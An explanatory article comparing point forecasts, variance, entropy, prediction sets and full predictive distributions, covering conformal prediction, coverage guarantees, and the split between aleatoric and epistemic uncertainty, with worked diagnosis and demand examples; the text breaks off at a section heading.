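# Prediction sets compared with point forecasts, variance, entropy and full distributions

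## Four ways to report an uncertain forecast

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's temperature, next month's sales or the illness behind a patient's symptoms. Forecasters report it in four main forms, which differ in how much they convey about uncertainty. A point forecast gives only a single value or label. A scalar summary adds one number for how uncertain the forecast is, such as a variance, an entropy or a confidence score. A prediction set gives a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, often 90% or 95%. When the outcome is a number, the set is usually an interval. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome.

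Point forecasts remain the usual form in nearly every field, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) observed. Statisticians used prediction sets before machine learning researchers did. In machine learning, the sets spread with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to turn any model's outputs into sets that contain the true outcome at a guaranteed rate.

### The same two forecasts in four forms

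Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, and a diagnostic model gives illness A a probability of 88%, B 10% and C 2%. Suppose a shop also forecasts tomorrow's demand for a product as a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 50 units and a standard deviation of 10. Assume for now that both sets of probabilities are correct.

| Form | Diagnosis | Daily demand |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | A | 50 |
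| Point forecast with a scalar summary | A, entropy 0.61 bits | 50, variance 100 |
| Prediction set (90%) | {A, B} | about 34 to 66 |
| Predictive distribution | A 88%, B 10%, C 2% | normal, mean 50, standard deviation 10 |

Even a point forecast requires choosing which value to report. For the patient, it is the most probable label. For demand, 50 is the mean, the median and the most probable value, because the bell curve is symmetric. In a lopsided distribution these values differ, so a request for a forecast no longer has one right answer. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* therefore recommends that the forecaster know in advance either the error measure or the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

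Variance is the average squared distance between an outcome and its mean, or Var(Y) = E[(Y − μ)²], where Y is the outcome, μ its mean and E the average over the distribution. The shop's variance is 100, so its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 10 units. Training a model to output a mean and a variance is so common that the programming library PyTorch has a built-in function for it, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). The paper also warns that real outcomes usually do not follow a bell curve, so the estimated spread may be unreliable even with unlimited data.

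Illnesses have no distances between them, so variance does not apply to the diagnosis as it stands, but entropy does. Entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible outcomes y and measured in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, when three outcomes are equally likely. For the patient, the terms are 0.162 for A, 0.332 for B and 0.113 for C, which add up to 0.607 bits. B contributes more than half of this total, even though the patient probably does not have it.

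Quantiles give the endpoints of an interval for demand. The τ-quantile of Y is the smallest value z for which P(Y ≤ z) ≥ τ; the median is the 0.5-quantile. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile. For a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, this is 50 ± 1.645 × 10, or 33.6 to 66.4, a width of 32.9 units.

For labels, the prediction set includes the most probable illnesses, added in order until their total probability reaches 90%. A alone has 88%, so the set also needs B, which brings the total to 98%. The set {A, C} would also reach 90% exactly, but {A, B} covers more with the same number of labels. Set size, here two labels, is the counterpart of width.

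Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome, Y. If X is what the forecaster knows about a case and C(X) is the set, the guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. The nominal coverage is 1 − α, so a 90% set has α = 0.1. This coverage is marginal, meaning it averages over all cases. Conditional coverage is stricter because the guarantee must hold within each kind of case, such as each patient profile.

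The corresponding property for a predictive distribution is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is calibrated, then among all patients to whom it gives 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C, 88% have A, 10% have B and 2% have C. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) writes this as E[Y | f(X) = p] = p, where f(X) is the model's list of probabilities and Y is a list of zeros with a one in the place of the true label.

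If a second patient has probabilities of 97% for A, 2% for B and 1% for C, the point forecast is still A, but the entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.22 bits and the 90% prediction set shrinks from {A, B} to {A}. With a scalar summary, the prediction stays the same and the uncertainty figure changes, whereas with a prediction set the figure stays at 90% and the prediction changes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) identifies this reversal as what distinguishes conformal prediction from most other machine learning methods.

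### Intervals for outcomes and intervals for parameters

Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals because both are ranges, often calculated from the same data. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future outcome, while a confidence interval is meant to contain an unknown parameter, which is a fixed feature of the process behind the data, such as its long-run average.

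Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, work through some numbers from 1900 that show the difference well. Students of Emanuel Czuber drew a ball from an urn of six, put it back, and after every hundred draws wrote down how often ball number 1 had come up. The first 19 counts average 16.53, with a standard deviation s of about 3.3. What will the twentieth count be? In 1935 the statistician R. A. Fisher gave a rule for such questions, on the assumption that the data are normal. With m past values, the interval is

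average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m),

where t comes from a table and is 2.101 for 95% and 19 values. In whole numbers, the interval for the twentieth count is 10 to 23. The count turned out to be 16.

The confidence interval for the long-run average uses the same formula without the 1 under the root, and runs from about 14.9 to 18.1. (The true value is known here, since one ball in six gives 16.67 per hundred draws.) The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new outcome. More data shrink 1/m towards zero but do not change the 1. If the shop had 10,000 days of records, its 90% confidence interval for mean demand would be about 49.8 to 50.2, but the prediction interval for tomorrow would still be about 34 to 66. If a manager used the confidence interval to forecast the next day's sales, it would contain the actual figure on roughly 1% of days.

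Another related interval is the tolerance interval, which should contain at least a given share of the whole population. In a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan compared these intervals, which all have the form of the sample mean plus or minus k standard deviations. The claim one can make about the interval depends on k.

A credible interval is the Bayesian version. The analyst starts with a prior distribution expressing their beliefs before seeing the data, updates it on the data, and reports a range that holds, say, 95% of the resulting probability. The range may be for a parameter or for a future outcome, and in the second case it is also a prediction interval. The 95% is the probability, given the data and the prior, that this particular range contains the true value. In the tradition of Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, the 95% is instead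 the probability, before any data come in, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the truth. Conformal prediction sets offer this second kind of guarantee. Shafer and Vovk accept that the Neyman guarantee is weaker but still find it useful, because it is worth knowing that 95% of one's predictions will be correct even if one cannot assign a probability of exactly 95% to each.

### From tolerance limits to conformal prediction

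Fisher's rule assumes a normal distribution. The first intervals that did not need this assumption came out of factory inspection. Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted guarantees about mass-produced parts, and in 1941 Samuel Wilks responded with tolerance limits, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008). Wilks used only the ordering of the sample. Mosteller (1968), in *Wilks, S. S.*, gives the example of measuring ten items from any continuous population. The probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and the largest. A year later Wilks studied how much of a second sample would fall between such limits. If the second sample is a single item, all eleven items are equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so the new one falls outside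 the range of the first ten with probability 2/11 and inside it with probability 9/11, or 82%. This range is therefore a prediction interval that doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution. Abraham Wald extended tolerance limits to several dimensions in 1943, and Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, made them valid for any distribution, continuous or not. Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, built on Wald's work and showed many ways in which a sample of n can divide a population into n + 1 blocks of known behaviour.

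Conformal prediction applied this reasoning about ranks half a century later. Angelopoulos and Bates date its invention to 1996–1999 and credit Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. In one of the earliest papers, *Learning by Transduction*, which first appeared in 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) reported a label and a degree of confidence in it instead of a set. In present terms, this is a point forecast with a scalar summary. They tried the method on handwritten digits from the US mail, telling 2s from 7s. It typically reported confidences of 90% to 95%, but it made 5 mistakes in 100 where an ordinary support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) made 1. They concluded that optimising the confidence and optimising the guesses are, to some degree, separate tasks. A variant that needs only one round of training followed in 2002, and Glenn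 Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing a book with Vovk.

### Validity, informativeness and ease of use

Three criteria recur in the literature on these forms, though not always under the same names. Validity means that the stated coverage or probabilities actually hold. Informativeness, which Shafer and Vovk call efficiency, is how far the forecast narrows down the possibilities. If two sets have equal coverage, the smaller is more informative. Ease of use is how readily a person or program can act on the forecast without misreading it.

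A forecast can easily be valid but uninformative. If A, B and C are the only possible illnesses, the set {A, B, C} always contains the patient's illness, and "zero or more units" is always right about demand, but neither forecast narrows the possibilities. Distributions can be uninformative in the same way. If 60% of a clinic's patients have A, 30% have B and 10% have C, a model that gives those three probabilities for every patient is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. The guarantee of conformal prediction does not rule this out. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even when the scores used to build the sets are random noise, in which case the sets are random collections of labels, large enough to reach the required coverage.

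An interval can also be too narrow for its stated probability. If the shop's distribution is correct, demand falls between 49 and 51 units only about 8% of the time, so calling that range a 90% interval misleads the buyer, even though it looks far more useful than 34 to 66. This is a practical danger with machine-learning models, whose probabilities may be badly off. The running total that produced {A, B} guarantees 90% coverage only if the probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2% are right, and much of the work on conformal prediction is about correcting the set when they are not.

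Ease of use is harder to pin down, partly because it depends on who is using the forecast. A program can easily process a full distribution. If the distribution is calibrated and the aim is the best result on average, the program can simply choose the action that would be best if the probabilities were true, a known result that *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) restates. A doctor can do something similar with three illnesses, but hardly with a thousand. A set is shorter to read, but it is not obvious how to act on it. The set {A, B}, for example, does not show that A is almost nine times as likely as B. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the value of such sets for human decisions "elusive" because the link between a coverage guarantee and what decision makers want is unclear.

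The bare point forecast would be best by this criterion alone, but it leaves out the uncertainty. A doctor needs no training to read "Illness A" and can start treatment at once. However, the first patient has a 12% chance of having something else, and the report would be the same for a patient at 40% A, 35% B and 25% C, who is more likely than not to have a different illness.

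## What variance, entropy and prediction sets each leave out

Variance, entropy and prediction sets can all be calculated from a predictive distribution, but none of them is enough to recover it, because very different distributions can have the same variance, entropy or 90% set. Comparing two forecasts that share one of these summaries shows what that summary leaves out.

### Equal variance, different intervals

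Variance does not show which side of the mean outcomes fall on, or how often they fall very far from it. For the shop's bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, the shortest 90% interval is 33.6 to 66.4. Suppose instead that regular customers always buy 40 units and passing trade adds an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, in which small values are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The mean and variance are unchanged, but the shortest 90% interval runs from the minimum of 40 to 63.

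Someone who knows only the mean μ and the variance σ² must allow for a distribution of any shape. Chebyshev's inequality, P(|Y − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k², holds for all of them, where σ is the standard deviation. Setting 1/k² to 0.1 gives k = 3.16, so the shop can promise only that demand will fall between 18.4 and 81.6 on at least 90% of days.

| Shape | Width of 90% interval at variance 1 | Interval for the shop |
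|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.29 | 33.6 to 66.4 |
| Exponential | 2.30 | 40 to 63 |
| Unknown (Chebyshev) | 6.32 | 18.4 to 81.6 |

If a buyer wrongly assumed a bell curve when demand had a 40-unit minimum, the interval of 33.6 to 66.4 would contain demand on about 93% of days. The interval would be valid, but a fifth of its width would cover demand below 40, which never happens.

The mean and variance are more misleading when a forecast has two peaks. If the shop sells 40 units on ordinary days and 60 on match days, and the two are equally common, the mean is again 50 and the variance 100, but demand is never 50. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, warn that in such cases the mean can fall among unlikely or even impossible outcomes. They also point to the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy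 that it has no variance. It still has a 90% interval, which doubles in width when the curve becomes twice as broad.

### Equal entropy, different sets

Suppose one forecast gives each of 16 labels a probability of 1/16, while another gives one label 1/2 and 64 others 1/128 each. Both forecasts have an entropy of 4 bits. For the first, this is log₂ 16. For the second, it is ½ × 1 bit from the most likely label plus ½ × 7 bits from the rest. However, the smallest set of labels that reaches a given probability can differ greatly in size between the two forecasts.

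| Probability the set must reach | 16 equal labels | Favourite and 64 others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 labels | 1 label |
| 56.25% | 9 labels | 9 labels |
| 90% | 15 labels | 53 labels |

Set size at a single level therefore does not rank uncertainty either. The forecast with a favourite looks much more certain at the 50% level, equally certain at 56.25%, and much less certain at 90%.

For labels, the average set size over all levels equals the average number of guesses needed to find the true label, starting from the most probable. This is 8.5 for the 16 equal labels and 17.25 for the forecast with a favourite. Goring and colleagues propose a similar average for continuous outcomes. In tests on artificial data, they ranked predictions by uncertainty and checked whether the most certain ones had the smallest errors. The average over all levels did better than variance, entropy and set size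 at one level in every setting. However, the task was to predict the most probable value, which suits a measure based on the densest part of a distribution. Their main results also relied on knowing the true distribution.

Entropy also does not show which labels are likely. The diagnosis of 88% A, 10% B and 2% C would still have an entropy of 0.61 bits if B and C swapped probabilities. If B is a minor infection and C is meningitis, a doctor would want to know that the probability of meningitis had risen from 2% to 10%.

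For numerical outcomes, the usual version of entropy is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral. It can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement. The shop's bell curve has a differential entropy of 5.37 bits if the shop counts in single units, but −1.27 bits if it counts in hundreds.

### One set for two diagnoses

A prediction set doesn't show how probable each of its members is. A patient with probabilities of 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for C gets the 90% set {A, B}. A second patient, with probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2%, gets the same set, because A alone falls short of 90% in both cases and A and B together reach 98%. A doctor cannot tell from the set alone whether A is probable or only as likely as B. Entropy does distinguish the two patients, at 1.12 bits for the first and 0.61 bits for the second.

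The set also does not show how bad a miss would be. Both patients have a 2% chance of C, and the set is {A, B} whether C is hay fever or meningitis. When the outcome is a number, it can also fall just outside the set or far outside it. On the shop's bell curve, demand exceeds 66 on about 5% of days and averages about 71 on those days. If a customer placed a bulk order of 500 units on one in five of those days, the central 90% interval could still be 34 to 66. A full distribution would include these bulk orders, but it would not include the harm that C would do.

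A forecaster can restore much of the lost information by reporting nested sets, which are sets at several levels, each containing the smaller ones.

| Level | 88% A, 10% B, 2% C | 49% A, 49% B, 2% C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | {A} | {A, B} |
| 80% | {A} | {A, B} |
| 90% | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| 99% | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

The two patients now look different, and a reader can work out rough probabilities. In the middle column, A alone reaches 80% but not 90%, so its probability is between those figures. In the right-hand column, neither A nor B reaches 50% alone, but together they reach 90%, so the more probable of the two must have a probability between 45% and 50%. With sets at every level, the reader could recover the whole distribution. In the middle column, B would enter the set once the level passed 88% and C once it passed 98%, so the probabilities of A, B and C must be 88%, 10% and 2%.

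The same works for demand, where the intervals are about 43 to 57 at 50%, 34 to 66 at 90% and 24 to 76 at 99%. The intervals don't show what lies beyond the widest one. The bulk order, which has a 1% probability, would extend a central 99% interval to 500 but leave a 95% interval unaffected.

### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

Even a full predictive distribution doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The forecast of 49% A, 49% B and 2% C might rest on thousands of similar patients, about half of whom had A and half B, or it might come from a model whose training data included nobody like this patient. Researchers call the chance variation in outcomes aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a gambler who must choose among roulette wheels without knowing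 how each one works. Studying the wheels would reduce the gambler's ignorance, but not the randomness of a fair spin. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, note a long-standing objection that a single distribution cannot distinguish indifference, meaning equal belief in several outcomes, from having no knowledge about them.

A common remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, and look at how much they disagree. Suppose every model in one ensemble gives the patient 49% A, 49% B and 2% C. In another ensemble, half the models give 96% A, 2% B and 2% C, and the other half give 2% A, 96% B and 2% C. Both ensembles have the same average forecast, but the models agree in the first and disagree in the second.

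| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 49%, 49%, 2% | 49%, 49%, 2% |
| 90% set from the average | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Entropy of the average | 1.12 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Average entropy of the models | 1.12 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Difference (mutual information) | 0 bits | 0.84 bits |

The last three rows follow from an identity in information theory,

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ),

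where Θ is the forecast of a randomly chosen model. H(Y | Θ) is the entropy that would remain, on average, if one knew which model was right, and researchers usually treat it as the noise. The mutual information I(Y; Θ) is how much knowing the right model would reduce the entropy, and they usually treat it as the ignorance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace this use of the identity to Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis and call it one of the field's most influential frameworks.

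### Which axioms entropy breaks

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accepted the identity but doubted that its terms measure noise and ignorance. They listed axioms that any measures of noise and ignorance should satisfy. These measures apply to a belief, meaning a distribution over possible forecasts.

No measure should be negative, and ignorance should be zero when the belief rests on a single forecast. Ignorance and total uncertainty should be greatest when the belief is spread evenly over all forecasts, and should grow when the belief spreads out while its mean stays the same. Noise and total uncertainty should grow when the belief moves towards the forecast that gives every label an equal chance. Ignorance should stay the same when the belief moves without changing its spread.

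Suppose a patient has a certain illness with unknown probability θ. A common way to represent complete ignorance is a belief spread evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. A second belief gives equal chances to θ being 0 or 1, as when a gene determines whether the patient has the illness and nobody has tested for it. The total entropy is 1 bit for both beliefs, although θ varies more under the second. The mutual information, which is meant to measure ignorance, is 0.28 bits for the even belief and 1.00 for the second, so it is lower for the belief that represents complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between forecasts more than ignorance.

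This example also shows a problem with the axioms. The belief about the gene has the same mean as the even belief but is more spread out, so the strict form of the spreading axiom requires it to have more ignorance than the even one. Another axiom requires the even belief to have the most ignorance, so no measure can satisfy both. If the spreading axiom requires only that spreading a belief out not reduce ignorance, the two beliefs must have equal ignorance.

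Mutual information also violates the axiom that moving a belief without changing its shape should leave measured ignorance unchanged. Alamri and colleagues calculate that when a belief spread evenly over values of θ from 0.45 to 0.85 moves to 0.3 to 0.7, mutual information falls from about 0.043 to 0.039 bits, even though the belief's width stays the same. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defends the axiom, arguing that a measure of ignorance should reflect only how much an agent knows, not the noise that this knowledge implies.

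Wimmer and colleagues also questioned whether noise and ignorance should add up to total uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, its ignorance and its total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two are measured on the same scale, the noise term must then be zero, even when the outcome is noisy.

Their experiments with image classifiers gave mixed results. As the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, the noise estimate fell in three cases out of four, although the noise in the images had not changed. When they reduced images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the ignorance estimate stayed low in most cases. The type of model also made a large difference, so the formula may not be the only cause of these results.

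### Replacements based on variance and on single labels

Although variance does not apply to a list of illnesses, it does apply to the question of whether a patient has A. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. If θₖ is the probability that a randomly chosen model gives label k, the total variance for that label is

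Var(Yₖ) = E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] + Var(θₖ),

where the first term on the right stands for noise and the second for ignorance. For the ensemble that disagrees about A and B, the ignorance term is 0.221 for A, 0.221 for B and zero for C, because every model gives C 2%. The scores show where the disagreement lies, which mutual information does not.

This measure stays the same when a belief moves without changing its spread, but it still ranks the belief about the gene (0.25) above the even belief (0.083), so it shares the fault that Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. The theorems of Sale and colleagues also imply that, with two outcomes, mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Wimmer and colleagues had claimed otherwise, but the mean also changed in their example.

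In practice, scoring each label separately mainly adds detail. When Sale and colleagues added up the scores for all labels and used the total to reject doubtful images, the results were close to those from entropy. On one patient's scan, the separate scores showed little uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask an expert to label more examples of only those two cancers.

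Variance can understate disagreement about rare labels. It cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average probability, so a label that averages 1% always has a variance below 0.01, however much the models disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the variance by 2μ to correct for this. Suppose one model in ten gives a rare, dangerous illness a probability of 10% and the rest give it zero. The average is 1% and the variance is 0.0009. If half the models give a common illness 47% and the other half give it 53%, the variance is the same, but after the correction the rare illness scores 50 times as high.

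The corrected scores add up approximately to the mutual information, and the approximation is best when the models are close together. For the ensemble that disagrees about A and B, the scores add up to 0.65 bits, but the true value is 0.84. Toure and Stephens provide a warning sign based on skewness, but it would not detect this case because the models lie symmetrically around their average.

They tested the scores on nearly 40,000 retina photographs, using a model that graded diabetic eye disease and passed doubtful cases to a doctor. The aim was to pass on images of serious disease that the model had misread as safe. Deferring by the scores for the serious grades reduced the risk of missing these images by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. However, the corrected score, like mutual information, changes when a belief shifts without changing its spread.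 Toure and Stephens show that this sensitivity is what lets a measure register rare labels, so no measure can register them and also ignore such shifts.

### The reply that axioms are modelling choices

Alamri and colleagues derive uncertainty measures from a loss, the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known, and argue that researchers should not choose the measures by axiom. A loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label produces the usual entropy and mutual information, while squared error produces the variance measures. The formulas for entropy and variance are therefore the same identity under two different losses.

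This explains why the measures disagree about the effect of moving a belief. With squared error, forecasts of 1% and 2% are as far apart as forecasts of 50% and 51%. With the logarithmic loss, a gap counts for more near 0% and 100%, where it changes the odds more. The even belief between 0.45 and 0.85 includes forecasts closer to certainty than the one between 0.3 and 0.7, so its mutual information is higher. Alamri and colleagues prove that only losses of the squared-error type leave disagreement unchanged under every such move, so requiring that axiom means choosing that type of loss.

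The argument is convincing as an explanation, and it is supported by the fact that two of the axioms conflict, so nobody can adopt all of them in full. But a hospital can't use the argument alone to choose a measure. It still has to choose a loss, which should depend on what it will do with the forecast.

The dispute also concerns whether ignorance is the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition and mutual information cannot both be right. In Young's example, a hidden coin decides the outcome in one setting, but all the training data come from another setting, where the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to it. The mutual information stays at one bit however much of this data is added, but a single observation from the first setting reduces it to zero. Alamri and colleagues agree that uncertainty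 is reducible only by a stated resource, such as data or a more flexible model. In their experiment, a model that could draw only straight boundaries remained too uncertain about a curved one even with more data. A larger neural network removed the excess uncertainty, which would otherwise have looked like noise.

The boundary between noise and ignorance may depend on the model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls it a modelling choice about where to stop refining. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for much practical noise but makes an exception for radioactive decay, which is random by physical law, so no richer model would make it predictable. *Position* (2026) argues that even cleanly separating noise from ignorance would not be enough, because a forecast can also fail when the kind of case changes. It therefore recommends modelling the inputs and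 outcomes together, so that unfamiliar cases can be detected too.

### Credal sets

Another option is to report the disagreement itself as a credal set instead of reducing it to a number. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, not of outcomes. It is usually convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. A forecaster can build one from an ensemble by taking the models' forecasts and all mixtures of them. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that distributions in the set assign to it.

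For the ensemble that agrees, the credal set is a single distribution, and A has a probability of 49%. For the ensemble that disagrees, A and B each have a lower probability of 2% and an upper probability of 96%, while C stays at 2%. The credal set distinguishes two patients whose average forecasts, total entropies and prediction sets are all the same. It can also represent doubt about both an event and its opposite. Chau and colleagues point out that with a single distribution, low confidence that a patient has A means high confidence that the patient does not.

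People who need to rank cases still want a single number. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) measure ignorance as half the greatest distance between two distributions in the set. If distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, their measure is 0.47 for the ensemble that disagrees. They measure noise as the probability that the most likely label is wrong. This probability varies across the distributions in the set, so noise is a range, from 4% for a single model to 51% for the even mixture. They note that reducing this range to one number is a further modelling choice and necessarily loses information.

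A credal set does not show which of its distributions are more plausible, so one badly trained model can widen the set as much as a good one. It is also harder to read than a short list of illnesses, but a forecaster can turn it into a prediction set by taking the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 90%. For the ensemble whose models disagree, this is {A, B}, which has a probability of 98% under every distribution in the credal set. Goring and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier that the original form of conformal prediction produces sets of this kind.

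## How a prediction set gets its coverage guarantee, and how far the guarantee reaches

If the standard deviation of demand is 15 units instead of 10, the shop's 90% interval of 33.6 to 66.4 contains demand on only about 73% of days. A forecaster can get a coverage guarantee either by assuming a model of how the data arise or by setting some data aside and measuring the forecast errors on them.

### Intervals that rest on a model

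Least-squares regression extends Fisher's rule to outcomes that depend on other quantities, such as price and weather. In its model, each outcome equals a weighted sum of those quantities plus normal noise with the same variance in every case. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that, under this model, the textbook 95% regression interval contains the outcome with a probability of exactly 95%. This holds for each combination of price and weather, not only on average over all of them.

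The guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong. If demand varies twice as much on promotion days as on other days, the interval will be too narrow on promotion days, no matter how many records the shop collects. Bayesian methods have a similar weakness. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the coverage of Bayesian neural networks depends on many assumptions that are false or can't be checked.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

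Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form of conformal prediction. The forecaster trains a model on one part of the data and keeps n other cases aside for calibration. The rest takes four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse an outcome y fits the model's forecast for a case x.
2. Calculate the score of each calibration case, using its true outcome.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
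4. For a new case, report every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the shop sets aside 99 days and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. The score can be the size of the forecast error in units. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 18 units, a forecast of 50 gives an interval of 32 to 68.

For the diagnosis, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true illness. If the cut-off, which is the 90th smallest score among 99 earlier patients, is 0.93, the set for a new patient contains every illness with a stated probability of at least 7%. The patient with 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C gets {A, B}. An overconfident model would have given very low probabilities to some patients' true illnesses, which would raise the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.985, the same patient would get {A, B, C}. The calibration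 step corrects for overconfidence without anyone having to find its cause.

### Why the cut-off works

The proof assumes only that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because the model was fixed before calibration, the n calibration scores and the score of the new case with its true outcome are exchangeable too.

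Suppose that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, so that the cut-off is the k-th smallest calibration score. If the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the cut-off and the set contains the true outcome. Otherwise, it exceeds the cut-off and the set misses the outcome. Coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

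With 99 calibration cases, k/(n + 1) is 90/100. Wilks used the same reasoning for ten measured items, but he ranked the measurements themselves instead of a model's errors. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is or how the data are distributed.

The "+ 1" matters most in small samples. With 100 cases, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, so the cut-off is the 91st. With 8 cases, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the set contains every possible outcome. Even the largest of the eight scores would be too low a cut-off, because the new score exceeds it with probability 1/9, or 11%, and only 10% of misses are allowed. A bounded 90% interval requires at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99.

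| Calibration cases | Cut-off for 90% | Average coverage | Standard deviation between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none (every outcome included) | 100% | none |
| 9 | largest score | 90% | 9.0 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 90% | 0.9 points |

Original, or "full", conformal prediction sets no data aside. For each candidate outcome, the forecaster adds the new case with that outcome to the data, retrains the model, scores all n + 1 cases, and keeps the candidate unless its score is among the largest. This uses the data more fully but can take a lot of computing. Tibshirani and colleagues describe it as a statistical test in which the set contains the outcomes for which the data, with the new case included, still look exchangeable. They also give a short proof of the known result that any method whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution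 must be a form of conformal prediction. A forecaster who wants this guarantee can therefore choose how to score the cases but must still rank them by score.

### One calibration sample may be unlucky

The 90% is an average over both new cases and possible calibration samples. A hospital calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for thousands of patients. If its 99 calibration patients happened to be easier to diagnose than usual, the cut-off is too low for all later patients.

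*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the realised coverage, meaning the share of all future cases that a given cut-off would cover. If the draws are independent, there are no ties and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, this is a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and roughly 6% of calibration samples would give the hospital coverage below 85%. With about 1,000 calibration cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

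A more cautious forecaster can choose a higher cut-off. With 99 cases and the 90th smallest score as the cut-off, realised coverage falls short of 90% in about 46% of calibration samples. With the 94th smallest, this happens in only about 6%, but the sets are larger. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a simple bound that is less precise than the Beta distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases is no more than α + √(−ln δ / 2n).

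Full conformal prediction has no such safeguard. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the prediction sets miss every new case on about a fraction α of training samples, while the other samples give enough coverage to keep the average at 1 − α. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave much better, but the coverage guarantee alone doesn't rule out this failure.

### An average can hide a badly served group

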